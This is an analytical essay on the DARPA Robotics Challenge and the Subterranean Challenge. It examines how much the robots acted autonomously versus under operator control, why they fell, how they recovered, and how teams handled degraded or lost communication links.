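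A fixed penalty for physical help could also discourage recovery. If a fallen robot needed 12 minutes to get up by itself, its team might do better to call for a ten-minute reset, depending on how much of the course the robot would have to repeat. Teams could also plan to use human help. According to TRACLabs, a team could give up five minutes and the point for climbing out of the vehicle to reduce the robot's risk of falling. That could be sensible, since MIT's and TRACLabs' robots each fell while getting out in one of its runs.

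The ten-minute penalty for a reset was reasonable if the reset represented sending in a second robot that was waiting outside the building. Without a second robot, the failure would have ended the mission. Atkeson and colleagues took the stricter view that robots are useless for disaster recovery if people have to rescue them.

Other contests have set different penalties. RoboCupRescue, a competition for rescue robots, imposes a two-minute penalty for a reset. The reason given in RoboCupRescue (2025) is to ensure "some level of measurable success". Under the RoboCupRescue (2026) rules, a robot also earns extra points for crossing a complex course while the operator's hands are off the controls.

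### The case for scoring outcomes

DARPA had good reason to leave operator input out of the score. Officials could see whether a valve had turned through a full circle, but not whether the operator or the robot had chosen a foothold. To judge that, they would have had to examine the software of 23 teams and agree on what counted as the robot's own decision.

Real control methods make this hard to decide. On the tilted blocks, TRACLabs' software proposed footsteps that the operator could adjust, which falls between the two invented runs. If the operator approved the plan unchanged, officials would have had to decide whether the person or the robot had chosen the footsteps. Counting commands would not have settled this, because the operator in run A could have marked all 20 footsteps in advance and sent them in one message.

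Because DARPA scored outcomes, teams could also divide the work between operator and robot as they liked, which suited the agency's aim of a partnership between people and machines. Atkeson and colleagues found that operators wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them. A penalty on operator input would have discouraged operators from taking over even when they could do the next step better than the robot. Operators' mistakes could still lose a team time or a point. According to the same review, each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, or a reset or other long delay.

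DARPA relied on the degraded link, instead of the score, to push teams toward autonomy. In Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams and research goals for the DRC's finale*, Pratt predicted that when robots had to get up after a fall, people would not be able to teleoperate them "with any reasonable performance". If that had been true throughout the course, only robots that could act for themselves would have earned many points, and DARPA would not have needed to score autonomy separately. But IHMC and NimbRo finished near the top with extensive teleoperation, so a high score at the Finals did not prove that a robot was autonomous.

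## How much did the robots do for themselves?

The scores did not record who controlled each step of a task, but researchers sat with the operators at the Trials and the Finals and took notes. Boston Engineering, which led this work for DARPA, reported that no robot worked without some operator input. Typically, a person recognized an object and marked its position. The robot's software then planned a movement and kept the robot balanced.

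### Inside the control rooms

Yanco and colleagues published the study of the Trials in 2015. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, by Norton, Ober and colleagues, followed in 2017. At the Finals, the researchers watched all 23 robots on the course, and 20 of the 23 teams also let them observe in the control room.

They divided each task into smaller steps, such as walking to the door, opening it and going through. For each step, they recorded the number of attempts, the time and any critical incidents, and compared these with the way the team controlled its robot. A three-level scale described how much work the operator did:

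| Operator's effort | Arm and hand | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Start a ready-made movement, usually with one click | Mark a destination and let software choose the footsteps |
| Level 2 | Drag a virtual hand to a new position and let software work out the joint angles | Steer, or order a number of steps in one direction |
| Level 3 | Set the angle of each joint | Place and adjust each footstep |

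A low level on this scale does not prove autonomy. An operator could turn the valve with one click because an engineer had programmed the wrist movement in advance and the operator had already marked the valve. Boston Engineering gave a similar warning because the top teams used very different amounts of autonomy.

On the tilted blocks, every team in the study used level 3. Some teams' software proposed footsteps, but the operators adjusted them one by one. No team let its software choose every foothold, as the software did for all 20 in the invented run B. The robots that crossed the loose debris instead of the blocks drove through it on wheels or tracks and pushed the pieces aside, so nobody had to place footsteps. They averaged 4 minutes and 47 seconds, compared with 7 minutes and 40 seconds for the blocks.

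The surprise task showed the limits of rehearsed movements. Pushing down the switch on the first day took 5 minutes and 36 seconds on average, and moving the plug on the second day took 11 minutes and 25 seconds. A robot that lost its grip on a door handle could repeat the same movement, because the handle stayed on the door. But a dropped plug hung near the robot's knees, where repeating the movement was useless, and the researchers saw no robot try to pick one up again.

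Crew sizes varied widely. IHMC had four people in its control room, only one of whom operated the robot. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) reports that NimbRo used nine people to control its robot during different tasks. Most teams designed their displays for the developers who would use them. One team's display, for example, was full of blocks and vertical lines that the researchers found hard to match to real objects. DARPA wanted robots that people without robotics training could control, but these contests did not test that.

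### Who did what at the valve?

The teams' methods differed in detail, but a valve turn with a virtual model went roughly like this:

1. The robot sends a camera picture and a laser scan of its surroundings.
2. The operator recognizes the valve and places a virtual model of it in the scan.
3. The operator or the software corrects the model's position.
4. Planning software proposes a path for the robot's arm.
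5. The operator watches a virtual arm follow the path and approves or changes it.
6. The robot moves its real arm and keeps its balance.
7. The operator checks whether the wheel has turned.

Placing the model in step 2 takes the operator little effort but gives the software a lot of information: what the object is, roughly where it is and how it moves. Seth Teller, one of the leaders of MIT's team, explained why this helps in Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*. A valve can move in only one way, so once an object is identified as a valve, the software can easily plan how to turn it clockwise.

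The preview in step 5 let the operator catch a mistake before the robot moved. John Carff, who operated IHMC's robot, said in *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* that he could place a virtual arm in the scene, see the path it would take, and confirm that it would not hit anything.

The robot did the most for itself in step 6. In the virtual contest, IHMC's control software exchanged data with the simulator 1,000 times a second, far faster than a person could react even over a perfect link. At the Finals, MIT's robot could take a quick step on its own when its software detected that it was about to fall.

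A robot could carry out the whole plan correctly and still miss the valve. Boston Engineering described robots that reached out, closed their hands and turned their wrists with the valve beside the hand. This happened mostly when the link was degraded, because the robot had moved since the last scan and its software had misjudged its new position. A person then had to notice that the valve had not turned.

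Doors worked in a similar way. For the Trials, IHMC built a virtual door that the operator lined up with the camera picture by eye, then right-clicked to order the robot through. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted as it moved, so the operator had to realign the door from time to time. Operators could also record a series of commands and replay it. A member of one of the Atlas teams said in Servo Magazine's *DARPA interviews* that the team had recorded general movements for opening a door and operating a drill.

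A spectator watching the robot open the door could not tell how much of the work a person had done, either in the control room or months earlier.

### What went with better results?

Boston Engineering found little correlation between a team's autonomy and its performance. MIT and NimbRo, for example, both scored seven points. Knight reported that MIT's operators could indicate roughly where a lever might be, and the robot would work out and perform the movement itself. NimbRo relied on much more direct control and finished about 16 minutes faster.

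Practice and simulating movements in advance mattered more. Among well-trained teams, those that simulated a movement before the robot made it were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Simulation was the only interface technique with a statistically significant effect. The number of operators had no significant effect, but the researchers still recommended small crews or a clear division of work within large ones.

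With 20 teams, only a large difference in these comparisons could reach statistical significance. Nineteen of the teams combined several kinds of sensor data in one view, which left only one team without such a view for comparison. The teams also chose their own methods, and a team with time to build a good simulation probably had time to improve other things.

Comparisons between more and less autonomous teams also partly reflect how stable their robots were. Seven teams had robots that could stand on wheels, tracks or several legs without actively balancing. These robots turned the valve in half the average time for all teams, while the others took about 20% longer than that average. The stable robots failed 2% of their attempts at the door, and the others failed 20%. An operator can give a stable robot less precise commands, because a bump against the doorframe is unlikely to knock it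 over.

The researchers showed that their observations had some predictive value. Using what they had learned at the Trials, they predicted 71% of the teams' scores at the Finals to within one point. The teams' own predictions were right 45% of the time, and random guesses would have been right 31% of the time.

The researchers also said that the teams' data use supported the finding about autonomy, whereas IWL had taken the successful robots' low data use as a sign of greater autonomy. Compression also lowers data use, so the researchers' direct observations of the operators are better evidence than either interpretation.

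### IHMC, from operated robots to automatic doors

IHMC finished second at the Finals. Knight called its approach a "sliding scale of automation", in which the operator took over more of the decisions if the robot was stuck or a simulation predicted trouble. The 2026 retrospective on the team's software called it direct teleoperation. Both descriptions fit a system in which software could plan a movement but a person started, checked and often adjusted each one.

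The team's four-person crew worked hard to prevent mistakes. Carff was the only one who sent commands. A co-pilot read from a checklist the team had compiled from mistakes in practice, and stepped in if Carff was about to make another. Two more people planned the order of the run, and one of them kept in touch with the field crew by radio. In the last weeks before the Finals, the team practiced several times a day.

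According to IHMC's final report, the team responded to the data limit in the virtual contest by building a display that showed the operator only the necessary information. This let the team keep the robot's autonomy "minimal". For the Finals, the worse communication link and the one-hour limit pushed the team toward more autonomy, and it added computer vision and a microphone. But these tools mainly helped the operator, for example by locating objects in the scene.

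After the contest, the team concluded that robots were not ready for disasters because they lacked balance, autonomy and the ability to recognize problems. During the contest, it had made up for these weaknesses by improving how the operator worked with the robot. Afterward, it began moving more of the work into the robot's software. In one early test, Atlas found balls on the floor, walked to them and picked them up by itself. The operator could pause the robot, correct a badly placed footstep and let it continue.

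Eleven years after the Finals, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* described the current software, which runs on the robot and contains a sequence of actions and rules for what to do if one fails. IHMC's newest humanoid, Alex, uses two color cameras in its head to find the door and its frame, and the software positions the hand relative to them. The robot therefore finds and aligns the door itself, which an operator did at the Trials.

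The robot can also detect some failures. If the gripper on an earlier humanoid, Nadia, closed all the way, it was not holding the handle, so the software started another attempt. In a 2024 test, a person repeatedly interfered while Nadia tried to pull a door open. Nadia retried five times and got through in a 44-second run. Alex took 65 seconds in a similar test in 2026.

| Robot and date | Test | Result |
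|---|---|---|
| Nadia, March 2024 | Go through a door with a push bar | 14 seconds, the team's record |
| Nadia, July 2024 | Go through three doors in a row | Passed two, fell after opening the third |
| Unitree H1-2, January 2026 | Open a pull door from a standing position | 32 successes in 32 attempts, in about 5 minutes |
| Alex, April 2026 | Walk up to a push door and open it | 11 successes in 11 attempts |
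| Alex, April 2026 | Walk up to a pull door and open it | 12 successes in 12 attempts |

The three tests from 2026 are the best evidence of reliability, but they cover only part of the task. In the repeated tests, Alex had to approach and open the door, while the H1-2, a commercial humanoid, only had to open it. None of these 55 attempts required the robot to walk through the doorway, where it can hit the frame, and Nadia's fall shows that a robot can open a door and still fail to get through safely. Alex also made few attempts. A robot that fails one attempt in five would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row, compared with less than 0.1% for 32 times in a row.

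People still contributed a lot before the tests began. An expert needed hours to create the sequence for a new push door, and minutes or hours to adapt an existing one. Before Alex opened the door of the laboratory's break room, for example, its developers adapted a mirrored version of another door's sequence. A prepared sequence is a large gain for a robot that opens the same door many times, but at a disaster site with an unfamiliar door, the team might have to do some of this preparation during the mission.

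Even so, the change since 2015 is large. In these sequences, the robot finds the door, opens it and retries after a slip without waiting for a person. A blackout would not by itself stop software that runs on the robot. But DARPA's throttle can explain only part of the change, because IHMC first worked on the new approach in a laboratory with a perfect link.

### Did the weak link work?

Pratt gave his most favorable verdict on the Trials, telling Communications of the ACM that teams had performed better under degraded communications than DARPA expected, and that robots in the top half of the ranking made substantial progress even during the bad minutes. People and robots could therefore finish tasks together over a poor link, but the robots were not necessarily autonomous, since SCHAFT won the Trials with a skilled operator who steered the robot in real time. Teller expected SCHAFT to lose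 some of this advantage if DARPA cut the link completely for short periods, but his prediction went untested because SCHAFT did not compete in the Finals.

After the Finals, Pratt made no great claims for the robots' autonomy. "They're mostly just puppets," he told Knight.

The journalist Erik Sofge called the whole contest a failure in Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. He pointed out that the winning robot needed almost 45 minutes for tasks that his young daughter could probably finish in ten, and that most robots that fell had to wait for people to lift them. He also noted that DARPA had originally planned for robots to climb a ladder, find a leaking pipe's valve and break through a concrete wall. At the Finals, they climbed four stairs, turned the only valve on the course and cut a small hole in drywall.

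Sofge was right that the Finals fell well short of the 2012 plan. But most of his evidence concerns balance, speed and the difficulty of the tasks, and he hardly discussed the communications link. Whether a robot stays upright doesn't show whether the robot or a person chose its steps. *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge*, a reply to the mockery of the falls, argued that the robots had come very far since the Trials, but also warned that people had controlled much of what readers saw. Sofge thought the contest could still prove valuable if DARPA held a harder one, as it had after every vehicle failed in the 2004 desert race.

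The dispute about the falls therefore leaves open whether the degraded communication link led teams to build more autonomous robots, better interfaces or better compression.

There is some evidence of autonomy. At the Trials, MIT's operators needed separate commands to make the robot locate a drill, walk to the table and pick the drill up. A few months later, they needed only one command for all three, which Teller expected to help if the link dropped out. At the Finals, Boston Engineering saw teams lose a lot of time because their operators waited for the next burst of data, so a robot that could keep working during the wait had an advantage.

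The evidence for better interfaces is stronger. KAIST, the winner, used a display with two virtual robots. One, a "ghost", showed where the robot was now, and the other showed where it had stood when the last detailed picture arrived, so the operator could judge the robot's distance from an object in an old picture. IHMC used its virtual valve in much the same way and completed the task with very few new pictures. Both methods depended on the slow link, which carried the positions of the robot's joints throughout the blackouts. Boston Engineering noted that a complete blackout would require much more autonomy.

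Compression made these displays possible, because a few hundred bits of joint positions could replace a new picture. NimbRo's tightly packed messages on the slow link are the clearest example. On this evidence, degraded communication mostly led teams to develop better ways to operate a robot with little data, and only a modest amount of autonomy. However, Boston Engineering also found that some successful teams had not designed their control methods around the data limits.

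Experiments with a single team could separate the three explanations. The team would repeat the same task over the same weak link and remove one possible source of its success at a time:

| Change to the run | If the team relied on autonomy | If it relied on its interface | If it relied on compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sends nothing for five minutes | The robot keeps working | The robot soon stops | The robot soon stops |
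| The operator gets plain camera pictures instead of the usual display | Little change | Much worse results | Little change |
| The software sends uncompressed pictures | Little change | Some delay | Much worse results |

Most teams would probably show a mixture of autonomy and operator control. The teams' logs could add detail if they recorded how often an operator moved a virtual object or changed a footstep the software had proposed. An operator who approved 19 of 20 footsteps unchanged would have contributed much less than one who moved all 20.

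These experiments would show how a team coped with the weak link, but not whether the team built those tools because of it. Testing that would require comparing similar teams that had prepared with and without the restriction. At the Finals, every team prepared for the same blackouts and one-hour limit, and IHMC gave both as reasons for adding computer vision.

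## Why did robots fail, and who got them going again?

When a run at the 2015 Finals went to plan, operators often did little more than mark objects and approve or adjust movements. Atkeson and colleagues wrote, in the version of their review printed in the volume by Spenko and colleagues, that operators usually detected errors themselves and typically needed full teleoperation to fix them. Operators had also caused many of the errors.

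### What the teams reported

For their review, Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams what had caused their falls, failed attempts, long pauses and operator errors. Taking part was voluntary. The researchers combined the answers with videos of the runs and what they had seen at the event as members of team WPI-CMU.

They partly wanted to settle a dispute between two teams from Carnegie Mellon. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, weighed 201 kilograms and had tracks on all four limbs, which made it very stable. It still fell, and its two runs went very differently. WPI-CMU's two-legged Atlas stayed upright on both days. One explanation was that CHIMP's operators had hurried and WPI-CMU's had not.

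The review found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. But hurrying caused problems for the operators, and may help explain why all of the top six teams had major operator errors.

The researchers also asked about autonomy, because the Japanese press had blamed a lack of it for the disappointing results of Japan's teams. They found that the teams' methods were surprisingly similar. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even during a single task. In their view, the most anyone could have expected was a robot that could obey an order like "Close valve 204" by looking up the valve on a map, walking there, recognizing it and adapting one of many stored plans for closing valves. No robot at the Finals could do this. Most had a single plan for each task, because the teams knew beforehand what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle to expect.

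Such specialized plans could fail after small changes. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the ground's height by four centimeters and fell as it came off the rubble. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had worked reliably on its own copy of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. Software bugs also survived months of testing at IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU, and one helped cause IHMC's robot to fall on the stairs.

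Self-reports are weak evidence of how common each cause was. Teams that did not reply may have had different problems, and each team decided for itself what to call an operator error. Atkeson and colleagues described their observations as "anecdotal rather than firm statistical results", because there were few teams and their robots differed.

CHIMP's team kept a more systematic record of its practice. *Developing a Robust Disaster Response Robot* (Haynes, Stager and colleagues, 2017) lists the results of 298 attempts at the tasks before the Finals, of which 37 failed. Operators caused 22 of the failures, software ten, hardware four and incorrect task setup one. In ten cases, an operator's command made the robot fall or get stuck. These figures come from one team, but they support the review's conclusion that operators were a major source of failure.

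### How WPI-CMU's robot avoided falling

WPI-CMU's robot took four seconds over each step, so the operators could pause it at any point. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues reported in *No Falls, No Resets* that theirs was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or physical intervention. The team scored 14 of 16 possible points over the two days and lost the other two points on the drywall task.

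The robot also had software that could detect a coming fall. A robot standing still stays up as long as its weight is over the area enclosed by the outer edges of its feet. While the robot used its arms, the software repeated these steps:

1. Estimate the position and speed of the robot's center of mass, the point around which its weight is balanced.
2. Calculate the capture point, which is the spot on the floor where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. If the robot is tipping backward, this spot lies behind its center of mass.
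3. Compare the robot's actual motion with the motion its software expects. Treat any difference as a push, for example from a wall pressing back against a drill, and shift the capture point in the direction of the push.
4. Check whether this corrected capture point is inside a safe zone, which is slightly smaller than the area enclosed by the feet.
5. If it is outside, cancel all arm movements and hold the current pose, while the balance software keeps running.

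After that, the operator had to work out what had happened and move the robot out of danger.

In one direction, the corrected capture point is

x + v√(z/g) + Fz/(mg),

where x is the position of the center of mass, v its speed, z its height, F the push, m the robot's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a 180-kilogram Atlas has its center of mass one meter above the floor and is drifting backward at five centimeters per second. The drift moves the capture point back by 1.6 centimeters. A steady backward push of 80 newtons, about the weight of an eight-kilogram object, moves it another 4.5 centimeters. An ordinary capture point leaves out the push, so it would miss most of the danger in this example.

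The team considered simpler warning signs. The position of the center of mass usually gave a warning too late because it does not account for speed. The point where the feet press hardest on the floor gave too many false alarms.

On the second day, the robot's right forearm broke as it began to cut the drywall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backward. When the corrected capture point left the safe zone, the software froze the robot, and the operator rebalanced it by remote control. The team lost the point for the drywall but could continue its run.

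The freeze had limits. The team assumed that any dangerous push came from the robot's own movements, because stopping would not help against an earthquake or a shove. They also switched fall detection off while the robot climbed out of the vehicle, because reliable reactions were too hard to program for that task. On the first day, the robot took a bad step on the rubble and ended up with its left foot across two blocks. The operators spotted the mistake themselves, stopped the robot and planned a way out.

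IHMC had a similar safeguard, which beeped to warn the operator when the capture point was about two centimeters off and beeped more often as the error grew. At four centimeters, the software stopped the arms. IHMC told WPI-CMU that the operator no longer had to check every movement three times for collisions. IHMC's robot still fell twice on the first day, so the alarm did not cover every kind of mistake.

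### How CHIMP got up

CHIMP's team put more effort into recovering from falls than into preventing them, because DARPA had originally said that robots would have to get up by themselves. The engineers used a simulator to design sequences of movements for three likely falls. Each sequence rolled the robot over and pushed it up onto its four limbs. The team tested this software on the real robot only twice, on padded mats, and did not expect to use it at the Finals.

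CHIMP's run on the first day began to go wrong when one of its arms got stuck as it climbed out of the vehicle. According to Haynes and colleagues, the robot had no software for this problem. The operators stopped the exit and tried various movements for eight and a half minutes until the arm came free. But a reporter watching from outside wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* that "the robot realized something was wrong" and repositioned itself.

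The fall came a few minutes later. Haynes and colleagues gave the times in minutes and seconds from the start of the run:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:30 | CHIMP pushes the door open, and its knees sag. The operators decide to steer it through themselves. |
| 17:47 | They correct the position of the knees slightly, which tips the robot's weight too far forward. |
| 17:52 | CHIMP falls and lies halfway through the doorway with its right arm under its body. |
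| 18:16 | The field crew prepares for a reset, but the operators decide to try to get the robot up. |
| 22:32 | The operators manage to roll CHIMP onto its side, which frees the arm. |
| 24:55 | CHIMP is back on its four tracks. |
| 27:22 | CHIMP stands upright again, after the operators have recalibrated its sensors and restarted a computer. |

An operator's command caused CHIMP's fall, but the robot also had no software that shifted its weight to keep it balanced, which its team thought could have helped. One could therefore reasonably classify the failure as either an operator error or a gap in the robot's abilities.

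IEEE Spectrum reported that CHIMP's prepared sequence could not work at first because the robot was at an awkward angle against the doorframe. The operators moved its limbs by remote control until it rolled over, and the prepared movements could then complete the recovery. NREC, the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that built CHIMP, attributed the recovery partly to the robot's "high-level of autonomy" (*Tartan Rescue Team*). The minute-by-minute account by Haynes and colleagues, who called the maneuvers semi-autonomous, is more convincing because it describes the operators trying one movement after another for about four minutes before the robot rolled over.

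Spectators could not see the operators' work. In Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, an eyewitness wrote that the robot CHIMP would move a limb and then "seem to consider its dilemma for a solid 30 seconds". The operators were probably deciding what to do next during those pauses.

The operators also had a good link during the recovery. Haynes and colleagues recorded that the disrupted communications began at 27:03, after the recovery, when CHIMP cleared the doorway. A later photo report in Popular Science instead described communication as extremely limited because the robot lay halfway inside. The best-known recovery of the Finals therefore tested the robot's toughness and its operators' skill, but not how either would cope with a blackout.

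CHIMP took 9 minutes and 30 seconds to stand up again after the fall, about as long as the ten-minute penalty for a reset. It finished all eight tasks in 55 minutes and 15 seconds. With a reset and the same checks afterward, it would have finished at about 58 minutes, or somewhat later if it had to open the door again. Getting up without physical intervention was more impressive than a reset, but it made little difference to the score.

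### Who did the work?

People had to physically help the robot after all the other falls at the Finals, according to Spenko and colleagues. Field crews used a gantry, a frame with a hoist, to lift the robot back onto its feet. No two-legged robot got up by itself. Atkeson and colleagues explained that Atlas was too top-heavy, and its arms too weak, to do so reliably.

| Incident | Who detected the problem? | Who decided what to do? | Who moved the robot? |
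|---|---|---|---|
| WPI-CMU's broken forearm | Software, which also stopped the robot | Operator | Operator, by remote control |
| WPI-CMU's bad step | Operators | Operators | Robot, following the operators' plan |
| CHIMP's fall | Operators and field crew | Operators | Operators, then prepared movements |
| Other falls | Operators or field crew | Team | Field crew, by lifting it |

Software detected the problem in only one of these incidents, and people decided how to recover in all of them. A robot that stops itself in time is still useful, because it gives the operator time to think. But without human help, WPI-CMU's robot would have stayed standing at the wall with its drill stuck, and CHIMP would have stayed on the floor.

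### When the link failed unexpectedly

On the second day, WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes, 12 times as long as the longest planned blackout. This happened in front of the stairs, where the full link should have been available, and the clock kept running. The robot stayed upright and later climbed the stairs. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that they could easily have programmed it to start the next behavior by itself if communication failed, and that they should have prepared for worse conditions than they expected.

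CHIMP had more serious trouble that day. Atkeson and colleagues understood that it lost communication during several tasks, including the drive, when the full link was scheduled, and that it crashed the car as a result. The photo report in Popular Science confirms that the vehicle hit a barricade, forcing an emergency shutdown, but does not give the cause of the crash.

Haynes and colleagues traced the network trouble to their own software, which had worked with six operator stations during practice but could not handle the eight they used at the Finals. They wrote that commands seemed not to reach the robot, so CHIMP repeatedly reached for the door handle at the wrong height and dropped its first drill. They did not list the crash among the consequences, so the explanation for it rests on what another team had heard. If commands did stop arriving during the drive, CHIMP needed a safe response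 no matter whose equipment had failed.

The planned blackouts did not test for such a response. Commands still got through on the slow link, so teams prepared by finding ways to work with old pictures. To prepare for a complete loss of contact, a team would have had to decide whether a robot that no longer received commands should stop, finish its current movement, start the next task or return to the last place where the link had worked. A team could score all eight points without making that decision.

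Waiting is safe for a robot standing in front of a staircase, but not for one driving a car. At ten miles per hour, a car travels about 4.5 meters per second. WPI-CMU's robot controlled the car's speed itself while its operators steered. If the link had failed during the drive, the car could have kept going with nobody steering, unless the software had a rule for lost contact. Automating only part of a task can therefore make a link failure more dangerous.

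Haynes and colleagues reported that CHIMP's team gave up two uses of autonomy when it learned that the slow link would always be on, because an operator could then do the work more easily. The team had developed and tested software that let the robot find its own way to a chosen spot indoors during a blackout, and had considered using its experience with self-driving vehicles for the drive. Atkeson and colleagues saw a wider pattern of teams making up for weak perception software by "over-relying on the human operator" and the slow link.

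### Is a robot that needs rescuing useless?

Atkeson and colleagues consider a robot useless if people have to rescue it, which makes sense for a radioactive building. A crew that can safely walk in with a hoist and lift a 180-kilogram robot can probably turn the valve itself. A fallen robot can also get in the way. CHIMP lay in the doorway for about seven minutes, and another robot would have struggled to get past it.

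But a robot may do its most important job before it falls. At Fukushima, a robot that opened a vent and then fell on the stairs would have been well worth sending. In other disasters, such as a fire that is nearly out, a crew might be able to go in for a few minutes to retrieve a robot, but not for an hour to work. Calling a robot useless because it needs rescuing is therefore too strong, although this is a serious weakness that a total score can hide.

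The claim also favors the researchers who made it, since it puts WPI-CMU's seventh-placed robot ahead of the winner. They did openly describe their own robot's failures, and they wrote that no robot at the Finals, including theirs, could have coped with the real Fukushima site. But they were generous to count CHIMP as useful on both days, since its second run included a collision and an emergency shutdown.

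They recommended that future contests ban physical rescue. Such a rule would reward robots that avoid falls or get up by themselves. It would also end many runs early, so observers would learn less about how those robots handle the later tasks.

### Were better interfaces the cheapest improvement?

Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem and left believing that it was the operators, who were responsible for much of the robots' success and many of their failures. They concluded that research on how people and robots work together would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance. They suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

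The safeguards at WPI-CMU and IHMC support part of this argument, since they prevented falls without changes to the robots' hardware. But the review did not compare the cost of better interfaces with that of other improvements. Practice may have been just as effective. In early March 2015, CHIMP's team could complete only about two tasks in an hour. After 38 practice runs, it could complete all eight with nearly perfect reliability, although its engineers had also improved the software. The later version of the review recommends training and practice alongside software safeguards.

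Operators also made many of the mistakes because they made most of the decisions. A team could reduce those mistakes by making the display clearer or by letting the software make more of the decisions. A "go" button requires the second approach, because pressing it in front of a valve achieves nothing unless the software can find the valve and turn it. When CHIMP lay in the doorway, its operators needed detailed control over its limbs because the prepared movements did not fit the way it had fallen. With only two buttons, they would have had to call the field crew.

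## What happened when the surroundings cut the link?

At the 2015 Finals, the slow link stayed on during every planned blackout, and a field crew could walk onto the course to lift a fallen robot. DARPA's next large robotics contest, the Subterranean Challenge, had neither safeguard. Between 2018 and 2021, teams of robots searched tunnels, underground city structures and caves for objects such as backpacks, cell phones and heated mannequins representing survivors. Rock blocks radio signals, so a robot that went deep enough lost contact with its operator completely.

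DARPA no longer needed a network emulator. When a competitor asked in 2018 how the agency would limit bandwidth, it answered that it had no plans to limit the links artificially and expected the courses to do so (DARPA, *Questions and Answers*, 2021).

### One supervisor, 45 reports

The contest began with the Tunnel Circuit, held in a research mine in August 2019, and the Urban Circuit, held in February 2020 in a nuclear power plant that never opened. According to *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022), each circuit had two courses with 20 objects, and DARPA added together a team's best scores from the two courses. DARPA cancelled a cave event because of the pandemic. In September 2021, eight teams competed with physical robots in the Final Event, on a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections in a large cavern in Louisville, Kentucky.

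DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) let only one person per team, the "Human Supervisor", exchange data with robots on the course, so one operator had to manage a whole group. In 2015, NimbRo had used nine people to control a single robot. Up to four teammates could change batteries and make repairs in a staging area outside the entrance. They could talk to the supervisor but could not see the maps or what the robots had found. No team member could enter the course, so a robot that fell stayed down unless it got up by itself.

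The rules did not ban teleoperation or even communication cables, but DARPA did not expect steering robots one at a time to be "a viable strategy" in such surroundings.

The run that decided the prizes lasted 60 minutes, with 40 objects on the course. A team earned one point for each report that named the right type of object and placed it within five meters of its true position. It could send 45 reports, including wrong and duplicate ones. Points counted from when a report reached DARPA's computer, no matter when the robot had found the object. If a robot found ten objects and then fell over out of radio range, its team would earn no points for them unless another robot came close enough to collect its data.

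Two teams tied for first place with 23 points:

| Team | Points |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |
| Explorer | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| Robotika | 2 |

The tie went to the team that had made its last successful report earlier. CERBERUS, a group of universities and companies from the United States and Europe, had scored its last point with more than a minute left, and won $2 million. CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, scored its last point with 25 seconds left, and won $1 million. According to Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, one of the CSIRO Data61 team's robots had fallen about 40 minutes into the run. In the final minutes, another robot got close enough to connect with it, and the detection that earned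 the team's last point came through.

### How long could a robot stay away?

CERBERUS relied mainly on four walking robots called ANYmals. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, explained how the supervisor could send one out of radio range:

1. The supervisor chooses an area and gives the robot a time budget, which ranged from 5 to 13 minutes in the prize run.
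2. The robot explores, chooses its own path, and stores its map and any objects it detects.
3. When the budget runs out, the robot's software plans a route back.
4. Once the robot is in range again, it sends its data. The supervisor checks the detections and gives it a new task.

The trip back could take as long as the trip out, so a robot with a ten-minute budget might be gone for 20 minutes. The team preferred several short trips to one long one because the supervisor could redirect the robots more often.

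A robot without a time budget had to stay in contact. It kept sending test messages to the base station, and if several in a row failed, it retraced its path until the link returned. It also retraced its path if it had not moved for a set time.

In the second of two 30-minute preliminary runs, the team kept every robot within communication range to protect them for the prize run. The robots explored less new ground than the day before, when one was allowed to go farther, and the team scored six points instead of seven. DARPA had changed the course overnight, so the one-point difference means little, but Tranzatto and colleagues attributed the smaller area to the restriction.

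In the prize run, the rule about retracing a path went wrong twice. DARPA had installed moving barriers that could close a passage during the run, and they blocked two CERBERUS robots. Both robots kept trying to go back along the blocked path, and only the supervisor could cancel that command. ANYmal 4 was within radio range, so he canceled it and sent the robot exploring again. ANYmal 1 was out of range. The supervisor didn't realize that it was still working, and it stayed stuck for the rest of the run.

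This accident is unusually direct evidence of reliance on oversight, because both robots had the same software flaw and only one could get help. The flaw delayed the robot that had a supervisor and ended the run of the other, ANYmal 1, which was active for only 31% of its 57 minutes on the course. ANYmal 1 still contributed 8 of the team's 23 points, and the final score does not show that anything went wrong.

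### What overloaded the supervisor

Tranzatto and colleagues wrote that operator errors were "a significant fraction of mistakes" in the Tunnel and Urban Circuits, but they gave no count. They blamed the pressure of the competition, the need to control several robots from several computers, and too little practice in unknown places. They noted that teams at the 2015 Finals had reported similar problems.

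For the Final Event, the team put everything on one computer with two main displays. One controlled whichever robot the supervisor had selected, and the other showed the shared map and incoming detections. In the final year, two people trained as supervisor, and the team held full rehearsals in a different underground site at least once a month. In the Tunnel Circuit, the supervisor had told each robot where to go and how to get there, but by the Final Event he mostly chose areas and left the route to the robot.

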